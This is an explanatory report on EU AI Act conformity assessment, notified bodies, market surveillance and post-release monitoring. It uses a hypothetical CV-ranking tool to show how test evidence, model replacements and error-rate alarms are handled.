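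The program drafted 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of the 356 items of evidence in them, 307 (86%) referred to a source in the company's documentation. The other 49 are useful as a list of possible gaps. But the 86% doesn't measure whether the sources support the claims they are cited for.

To check the reasoning, Ikhwantri and colleagues trained a smaller model to judge whether one statement supports another. It agreed with an independent auditor's records on 21 of 24 pairs of statements (88%). A sample that small is consistent with a true error rate of up to 29%, even if the pairs were independent. The product's owner, who is also a co-author, considered this version's answers technically correct in 42% of the examples reviewed. A language model acting as judge put the figure at 25%. The researchers acknowledge that the drafts can't guarantee success in a legal audit.

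Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models could find some flaws, but they sometimes made things up or wrote comments too generic to help, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still needed.

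All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better. The choice of measures is a more lasting problem, because a coherent and informative review can still miss the flaw that matters. A more revealing test would plant known flaws, such as a set of British test applicants in an Irish case, and count how many the reviewer catches. Companies need this evidence before they rely on automated review, because a program that can produce 70 tidy cases also makes paperwork much easier to produce.

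### What each piece of evidence supports

The company tested its tool for use in Ireland. An American employer couldn't rely on those results, for the same reason that British applicants couldn't stand in for Irish ones. The US column in the table therefore lists the rules that the same kind of evidence would support if the company repeated the tests with American applicants.

| Evidence | EU provision | US provision | What it still lacks |
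|---|---|---|---|
| Signed approval of the 5% limit | Articles 9(8) and 15(1) | Title VII: helps explain why the cut-off is related to the job | An accepted benchmark for hiring tools |
| Accuracy report: 12 errors in 400 | Articles 9(8), 15(1) and 15(3) | Title VII: some support for job-relatedness; Texas AI Act: metrics on demand | Data on how applicants perform once hired |
| Error and selection rates by group | Articles 10(2) and 13(3)(b) | Local Law 144, if an independent auditor calculates the impact ratios; California employment rules | Enough applicants over 55 |
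| Comparison of test applicants with real ones | Article 10(3) and (4) | Title VII: supports a validity study's choice of sample | Information on people who could not complete the application form |
| Paired tests that change one detail of a CV | Article 10(2) | California employment rules: evidence of testing for bias | Power to detect subtler effects, such as that of an unusual career path |
| Tests with altered CVs and hidden instructions | Article 15(4) and (5) | No specific hiring rule | Cover for new kinds of attack |
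| Study of 80 recruiters | Article 14 | Colorado SB 26-189: relevant to human review, from January 2027 unless delayed | A good result: recruiters rescued only 22% of wrongly rejected applicants |
| Assurance case | Article 11(1): helps demonstrate compliance | No hiring rule requires one; useful in a lawsuit | Challenge by someone outside the company |

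## How providers, notified bodies and authorities assess the evidence

The company that makes the ranking tool assesses its own technical file. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, no outside body has to read its test reports or question its 5% limit before employers start using the tool. The same is true of nearly every other use listed in Annex III. Outside assessment before release applies mainly to biometric systems and regulated products.

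### The routes to release

| System | Assessment procedure | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as hiring tools and essay-marking software | Internal control (Annex VI) | Provider |
| Biometric systems, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Provider's choice of Annex VI or Annex VII | Provider or notified body |
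| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | Notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body |

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the three checks that make up internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical file to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements of Section 2. It checks that the design process and the arrangements for monitoring after sale match the file. The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, registers the system in an EU database.

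The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), which predates the Omnibus, breaks the conformity assessment into questions, such as whether a risk management system is in place. The provider should attach a test result or a record to each answer.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VI has no equivalent of the repeat audits in Annex VII. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessment bodies.

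The biometric systems in the table identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use such a system, a public authority replaces the notified body. The original text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* gives this role to the market surveillance authority.

Under the 2024 text, some regulated products could pass without anyone examining the manufacturer's quality management, because the law specific to those products required only an examination of the product. Jacobs and colleagues consider a one-off examination inconclusive for AI that keeps learning or that nobody can fully predict. The Commission's proposal for the European Union's Omnibus would have added an assessment of quality management, but it would also have dropped the notified body's powers to examine data and order tests.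 The final Omnibus text includes both the assessment and those powers.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. A toy maker whose toy contains high-risk AI may do this only if it also follows standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. Those don't exist yet, so the toy maker would need a notified body if the rules applied today.

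EU law exempts most custom-made medical devices from third-party assessment, even dangerous ones. The AI in these devices is therefore not high-risk under Annex I, so the Act's testing duties do not apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software for diagnosis or treatment decisions that could cause a death.

### What a notified body may examine

A notified body that follows Annex VII assesses both the provider's quality management system and the technical file. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it can go progressively deeper:

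1. It reads the documentation for both.
2. It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as its task requires. This access may be remote.
3. It may ask for more evidence or tell the provider to run further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. It may examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

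Suppose a company sells software that identifies banned spectators on a stadium's cameras. The company reports few false matches in its file, but the notified body finds that nearly all the test images show people in daylight. The notified body can require a test at an evening match and, if the results still look doubtful, run its own test with volunteers in the crowd. It would rarely need the model's parameters, because it can count false matches without them.

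If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data caused the failure, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After a system passes, the body carries out periodic audits and may test the system again.

The provider chooses its notified body and declares that it has not submitted the same application to another. The declaration makes it harder to apply to several bodies at once, but a provider can still start with the one with the most lenient reputation.

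### What authorities may demand after release

A market surveillance authority can examine the ranking tool more closely than any outsider was required to before its release. Article 74 gives it full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. It can also obtain the source code on a reasoned request, if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests and checks based on the data and documentation have not been enough.

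The EU's general regulation on market surveillance also lets officials inspect premises unannounced and buy products under a cover identity. To test a hiring tool, they could pose as an employer, upload CVs that experts have judged qualified, and count how many the tool rejects. This test is a better check than reading the file because the company can't prepare for it.

An authority that finds a breach can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within at most 15 working days. The Omnibus also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. If a 58-year-old applicant complained of age discrimination, an equality body could ask for the tool's error rates by age.

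The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model that the same company or corporate group developed, with exceptions such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. The second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The ranking tool runs on a licensed model, so a national authority supervises it. If the model's developer sold its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool.

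The AI Office can inspect premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order a company to give access to its system or to preserve data. It can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request but can face a fine for giving misleading information in reply. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

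Authorities need enough staff to use these powers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before it gained the power to demand access to frontier models. The Omnibus provides for the AI Office to have "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure.

### How many notified bodies there are

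The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act by late 2026 is unclear, but a shortage seems likely. Each country needs an authority to designate them, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most countries were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for setting up their authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some countries are late appointing the authorities that designate bodies for AI-enabled medical devices. Providers that need an assessor can search NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies.

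The total number of notified bodies would not show whether there are enough of them, because each is designated for only certain systems. The Omnibus created 11 codes for product laws, three for biometric systems and eight for types of technology. A body with the codes for medical devices and image analysis could assess software that reads X-rays, but it would need another code to assess a device that uses a language model to write the report.

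The Omnibus is meant to speed up designation in two ways. A body can submit a single application under both the AI Act and a product law, if the product law offers such a procedure. A body already designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act.

Bodies that already assess products may also assess AI before they are designated under the Act, if an authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. The article sets only that deadline, but a recital describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the AI duties for products begin. If so, the power would help only manufacturers that want an early assessment.

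The Commission also has a new role before release. When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body. The provider pays that body directly. This arrangement excludes regulated products, so it will mostly apply to biometric systems built on a company's own general-purpose model.

### Cybersecurity evidence from another law

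Under Article 42(3), compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The recitals limit this to requirements that the declaration of conformity under that Act covers. An assessor should therefore check whether the declaration covers the attacks listed in Article 15(5). If it covers passwords and security updates but not instructions hidden in CVs, the company still needs separate evidence of how the ranking tool handles those instructions. The company may be unable to use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements and may not cover a tool that employers use purely as an online service.

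Some products need a notified body under that law too. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IV*, countries must strive to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026. Notified bodies under the two laws may compete for the same specialists.

### How to assess a weak file

A draft European standard, prEN 18285, would give assessors a common method. According to VDE, a German technology association that also tests products, the draft sets out the phases of an assessment, the evidence needed for each requirement, and the roles of provider and assessor. Until the standard is ready, assessors working for a provider, a notified body or an authority can follow the steps below.

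Suppose a rival company sells another tool that ranks applicants for administrative jobs in Ireland. Its file requires the company to show, with 95% confidence, that the tool wrongly rejects no more than 5% of qualified applicants. A signed report states that the tool wrongly rejected 6 of 200 qualified applicants, or 3%. The file also states that the tool treats all groups fairly.

The assessor first checks whether the system in the report is the one on sale. The report covers version 2.1, but customers are using version 2.4. The company's website also recommends the tool for hiring nurses. The 3% figure may be correct, but it isn't evidence about nurses or about the current version.

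Next, the assessor traces each claim to its evidence, because starting from the evidence makes it easy to overlook a claim that has none. A manager signed the 5% limit a week after the test, which breaches Article 9(8). Six errors in 200 also give an upper bound of 5.8%, so the tool fails the limit even on the company's own figures. The only evidence for the fairness claim is a policy document with no error rates for any group.

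The assessor then reruns some of the tests, and must choose the cases at random without the company's help. Fifty of the 200 would be a reasonable sample. If ten of the 200 records are wrong, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only two are wrong, the chance is 44%. A rerun is therefore likely to expose widespread carelessness but may miss one or two altered results. The company must supply version 2.1 for the rerun, and the assessor should allow for slight variation in a language model's answers between runs. In this case the results match the report.

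Missing negative results call for a different kind of search, because a rerun can test only the cases that the company kept. The assessor looks for gaps in numbering and totals that don't agree. The report describes "run 4", but the file has nothing on runs 1 to 3. The experts' spreadsheet lists 212 qualified applicants, 12 more than the report. A log shows that engineers removed 12 scanned CVs as unreadable, and that the tool had rejected nine of those applicants. With them included, the error rate is:

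(6 + 9) ÷ 212 ≈ 7.1%

Real applicants send scanned CVs, so the company had no good reason to leave them out. The observed rate is now above the limit, whatever the confidence level.

The assessor also asks who did the work. The head of sales chose the two experts, neither of whom has ever hired an administrator, and the engineer who signed the report earns a bonus if the product launches on time. Their judgements may still be right, but this is a good reason to have experienced recruiters judge a sample of the applications again without seeing the first answers.

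Finally, the assessor writes a separate conclusion for each claim. The file contradicts the accuracy claim, does not support the fairness claim, and contains no evidence about nurses. A single verdict of "acceptable with comments" would be misleading, because the sales team would quote "acceptable" and omit the comments. A notified body would have to refuse this file a certificate. But hiring tools don't go to a notified body, so it is up to a manager at the company that wants to sell the tool to refuse to sign the declaration.

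### Self-assessment or an outside assessor

The case for self-assessment rests on knowledge, cost and capacity. The provider knows its system best. According to a recital to the Act, professional certifiers mainly have experience with product safety, while many Annex III risks are of a different kind. The recital therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system. That looks low for any assessment that includes new tests, given that experts had to read 2,000 applications to test the ranking tool once.

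The EU's new medical device regulation required more assessments than notified bodies could carry out. By October 2022, they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. The EU then extended the deadlines, in some cases to the end of 2028. The AI Act would probably have run into the same problem if every hiring tool and exam system had needed assessment by a notified body from the start.

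The argument against self-assessment is that the provider has an interest in the result and may be the only one who ever examines the evidence. Suppose an authority examines one file in 50 each year and detects 80% of the bad files it examines. A company with a bad file then has a 1.6% chance of being caught each year. For a start-up whose maximum fine is €120,000, the expected fine is at most €1,920 a year, far less than a proper test would cost. The risk of losing its only product is a stronger deterrent, but the company may reasonably guess that nobody will check, and New York City's experience with bias audits suggests that such a guess can be right.

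Product liability law does little to fill the gap for hiring tools. Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that the CE marking does not protect them from product liability claims. But the EU's product liability rules compensate people for harm such as injury and damaged property, not for a missed interview. A rejected applicant would have to rely mainly on discrimination law.

Outside assessors can miss faults too. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had assessed the company's quality management. According to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. The Court held that notified bodies had no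 general duty to inspect business records or test devices, although they had to act if there were signs that a device might not comply.

EU law now requires unannounced audits of many device manufacturers. Annex VII of the AI Act requires only "periodic" audits and doesn't mention unannounced ones. It does oblige a notified body to run its own tests when it isn't satisfied with the provider's, but a body that only reads documents may be satisfied with poor tests if the documents are well written.

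The way an assessor is chosen and paid also affects what it reports. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there that assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the normal arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories went on to pollute less. AI assessors in Europe work under stricter supervision, so the effect there might be smaller. But under Annex VII the provider still chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement that caused much of the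 misreporting in Gujarat. The Commission's new procedure for systems under the AI Office removes the choice, though the provider still pays.

The argument is moving to medical AI. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns against taking medical devices out of the AI Act as part of a wider reform of device law. In a separate statement, TÜV-Verband says exemptions from the Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. The association represents TÜV Rheinland and Germany's other TÜV testing companies, which earn money from such tests. Its warning is still plausible, because a device law written for physical products may not require anyone to examine training data.

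Sending every hiring tool's file to an assessor chosen by the provider would be slow, and the evidence from Gujarat gives little reason to expect honest results. Authorities would do better to pick self-assessed files at random, rerun some of the tests and publish what they find. They already have the powers to do most of this, but they need staff who can spot discrepancies such as a drop in the number of applicants from 212 to 200.

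## Keeping the evidence valid when models, suppliers or uses change

The signed test report for the ranking tool covers one version. The language model inside the tool belongs to another company, which can replace it with a newer one at any time. If it does, the technical file will still give a 3% rate of wrongful rejections, but nobody will have measured the rate for the version employers are using.

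### What the model's supplier has to provide

The tests a supplier usually runs on a new model can't validate the ranking tool, because they don't cover the tool itself with the company's own cut-off and applicants. This holds even if the supplier has good reason to call the model better. Suppose the new model ranks applicants just as well as the old one but scores everyone three points lower. A benchmark that compares rankings would show no change, but the tool rejects everyone below a fixed score, so it would turn away more qualified people.

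To test the tool properly, the company needs information from the supplier and access to the model. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, gives it some of that information. Providers of general-purpose models must document them well enough for companies that build on them to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and comply with the Act. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, maximum input size and the origin of its training data, but not evaluation results. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them under Article 55 and document the results for the AI Office, but they don't have to do so for customers.

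Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model, tool or service in it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. According to *Recital 88*, suppliers often contribute to the training, retraining and testing of such systems. The EU's Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies and made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines.

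Article 25(2) covers a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that builds a CV filter on a general-purpose assistant. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the assistant's original provider must cooperate with it. Under the Omnibus, this cooperation includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted technical access, "including for testing and validation".

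The ranking tool's maker licensed a model, not a finished system, so it has to rely on Article 25(4). The list in Article 25(2) is still a good starting point for its contract. The contract should also fix the model's version, require notice of any replacement, let the maker test the new model before the switch, and keep the old one available until the new one passes.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components, such as a program for reading PDFs, under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, although developers of open models without systemic risk are exempt from Article 53(1)(b). A practical advantage of open models is that a company running its own copy decides when to replace it.

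A supplier can avoid the duties in Article 25(2) by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE, writing before the Omnibus was final, found it unclear whether such a supplier could still have duties under Article 25(4), which has no similar exception. The final text suggests that it could, since the exception applies only to "this paragraph". But a company that used the system for hiring would break the supplier's terms and could suddenly lose access, so it would do better to find another supplier.

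Written agreements are also hard to obtain in long supply chains. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company may rent a model through a cloud service and have no contract with the model's developer. An AI agent may also consult a website whose operator does not know that a high-risk system is using it. If the company can't get an agreement covering an input, it should test how the system behaves when that input changes or disappears, or design the system to work without it.

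### When a change counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. An employer or reseller that makes one becomes the provider.

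CERRE describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are probably a substantial modification. It is harder to classify routine retraining on the past year's applications, a lower cut-off set through the vendor's own menu, or the vendor's replacement of the underlying model.

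Read literally, a change that makes a system more accurate also "affects" compliance. The Blue Guide supports a narrower reading, because it treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance and looks for new hazards or higher risks. But the provider can't apply either reading to a new language model without first measuring its error rates, so it has to test the change before it can classify it. A provider can work through a change in four steps:

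1. **Compare the versions.** List what has changed in the model, the instructions to it, the other software, the settings and the intended purpose, including anything a supplier changed.
2. **Identify the affected claims.** Use the assurance case to trace each changed part to the claims that depend on it.
3. **Rerun the linked tests.** Engineers call this regression testing. It shows whether something that used to work has stopped working. The acceptance limits should stay the same.
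4. **Decide whether the system needs a new conformity assessment.** Record the reasons, especially if the answer is no.

The table applies these steps to the ranking tool.

| Change | Tests to rerun | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the recruiter's screen | Whether recruiters still notice and correct mistakes | Probably not, if oversight is no worse |
| New program for reading CV files | Accuracy and altered CVs | Probably not, if the tool still meets every limit |
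| New language model | All of them | Safest to assume so, unless the company planned the replacement |
| Extension to nursing jobs | All of them, with nursing applications | Yes, because the company assessed the tool only for administrative jobs |

CERRE considers the law ambiguous when a provider extends a system within a single use listed in Annex III, as in the last row. I think the answer for the ranking tool is fairly clear, because the company wrote "administrative jobs" into the intended purpose. A provider that had written "office and care jobs" and tested both would not have this problem.

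According to CERRE, the Blue Guide lets a manufacturer doing a new conformity assessment skip tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect. This helps when the recruiter's screen changes but hardly at all when the language model is replaced, because nobody can tell from release notes which CVs the new model will score differently.

Small updates can also add up. If five updates each raise the rate of wrongful rejections by 0.4 percentage points, the rate goes from 3% to 5%, even though no single update looks serious. The company should compare each version with the one it originally assessed as well as with the previous one. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider requiring periodic checks for such build-up, though it also wants routine updates to stay outside the rules on substantial modification.

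An update to one product can also invalidate the evidence for another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses software that estimates patients' risk before surgery, and the software's maker improves the estimates for elderly patients. A second system uses those estimates to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The second system was validated with the old estimates, so it may now perform worse even though it has not changed.

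### Planning changes in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them in the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical file.

A supplier's new model isn't a system that keeps learning, so this exception doesn't clearly cover it. But the definition in Article 3(23) excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, so the ranking tool's maker can still plan for a replacement. Writing "we may update the model" in the file shouldn't be enough, because an assessor can't evaluate a statement that vague. Before a replacement exists, the maker can commit to the tests it must pass.

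US medical device law has a more developed version of this idea. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024. The guidance recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria and release the update;
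- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan as part of a device's application, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission if it follows the protocol. For example, the maker of software that flags possible strokes could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if the software still catches at least 90% of strokes. The maker couldn't use that plan to add tumour detection.

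The ranking tool's maker could write a similar plan. It might allow only newer models from the same supplier and require each to meet the 5% limit, with 95% confidence, on 400 new qualified applicants. The main difference is that FDA reviewers examine a device maker's plan before anyone relies on it, whereas the ranking tool's maker would approve its own. A market surveillance authority could later decide that the plan was too vague to count, but by then the new model might have been screening applicants for a year.

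### Choosing a sample and an alarm

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and check whether the system still complies. The provider must follow a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical file. Under the Omnibus, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, only three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. Article 72 sets no sample size or alarm level, so the provider must choose both.

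Suppose the company checks the tool every quarter. It draws a random sample from all recent applications, including rejected ones, and experts judge them as they did for the original accuracy test. The company wants to detect a rise in the rate of wrongful rejections from 3% to 6% without too many false alarms.

| Qualified applicants in the sample | Wrongful rejections that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 3% | Chance of an alarm at 6% |
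|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 3% | 39% |
| 200 | 11 | 4% | 66% |
| 400 | 19 | 4% | 88% |

With 100 qualified applicants, the company would miss a doubling more than half the time. It chooses 400 and sets the alarm at 19 wrongful rejections. About one applicant in five is qualified, so the experts have to read roughly 2,000 applications a quarter. The chance of at least one false alarm each year is about 13%.

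Then the supplier replaces the model without notice. In the next sample, the tool wrongly rejects 24 of 400 qualified applicants, or 6%. If the true rate were still 3%, the chance of 24 or more wrongful rejections would be about 0.1%. The upper bound on the true rate is now 8.3%, so the company can no longer show that the tool meets its 5% limit. The tool may still meet it, because the true rate could be as low as 4.2%.

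### Why the selected applicants are not enough

It would be much cheaper to ask employers whether the tool's recommendations were good. Suppose the old and new models each sort 2,000 applications, 400 of them from qualified people:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and recommended | 388 | 376 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 240 | 200 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 62% | 65% |
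| Qualified but rejected | 12 (3%) | 24 (6%) |

Employers see only the recommended applicants, so they would think the tool had improved slightly. The company can find the extra wrongful rejections only by checking the rejected applicants. Even with the new model, fewer than 2% of rejected applicants are qualified, so the company would learn very little from reading a few dozen of their applications.

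### Responding to the alarm

The company should first stop the harm. If its contract kept the old model available, it can switch back. Otherwise it should stop marking applicants "not recommended" and tell recruiters to read every application. Before changing anything, it should save the logs, the settings and the new model's answers, because the supplier may replace the model again.

To find the cause, the company runs the 400 qualified applications from its original accuracy test through both models. The old model wrongly rejects 12 and the new one 24. Both models reject eight of the same people, so the new model rejects 16 whom the old one recommended and recommends four whom the old one rejected. If the models were equally good, a result at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur about 0.6% of the time. The new model also scores everyone about three points lower. The company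 can lower the cut-off to compensate, but it must then test the tool on new applications and complete a new conformity assessment, because it had not planned this replacement.

Article 20 also requires the company to tell employers about the problem. Employers should then reconsider applicants the tool has rejected since the change. If 100,000 qualified people a year apply through the tool, three months at 6% instead of 3% means about 750 more wrongful rejections. A quarterly check is too slow on its own, so the company should also run the 400 stored applications through the live tool every night. That costs very little and would probably have revealed the new model by the next morning. The nightly check would not detect changes in the applicants, such as a growing share of CVs written with AI, so the quarterly sample is still necessary.

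The company may also have to report the problem to the authorities. Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A higher error rate is not necessarily a serious incident, but the tool might have breached discrimination law if the extra rejections fell mainly on older applicants or women.

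artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out the deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until it has told the authorities. The ranking tool's maker should therefore tell them before it starts adjusting the new model's cut-off.

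The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025. The article formally took effect in August 2026, but the rules that make a hiring tool high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the tool's maker doesn't have to report anything under the article before then.

### The limits of continuous assurance

Some engineers want to connect the assurance case directly to monitoring data, an approach called continuous assurance. For the ranking tool, an alarm would automatically mark the claim about wrongful rejections as unsupported, and a change in applicants' qualifications would do the same to the assumption that test applicants resemble future ones. This is better than an assurance case that nobody reads between audits. But a claim that nobody monitors will never trigger an alarm, and on a dashboard it can look the same as a claim that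 the data supports.

Small groups are hard to monitor for the same reason they are hard to test. If a tenth of qualified applicants are over 55, each quarterly sample contains about 40 of them. Even with a full year's sample of 160, the company would have only about an even chance of noticing that wrongful rejections in this group had doubled.

Employers also hold much of the data. Article 72 allows deployers to supply data to the provider but doesn't oblige them to. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But logs of scores are of little use if the employer has deleted the rejected CVs. The company should settle access to applications in its sales contracts, within the limits of data protection law, because an employer has little reason to agree later.

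The best evidence of whether someone was qualified is how well they do the job, but it may take a year to arrive, and for rejected applicants it never does. An employer could interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants, but most would be unqualified, and many employers would refuse to take the time. The supplier may have replaced the model twice before the first job results come in, so those results will be weak evidence of the current version's accuracy. The company can still use them to check whether the people the experts judged qualified turned out to be good at the job. If they didn't, the company has been measuring every version against the wrong standard, and changing the model won't fix that.
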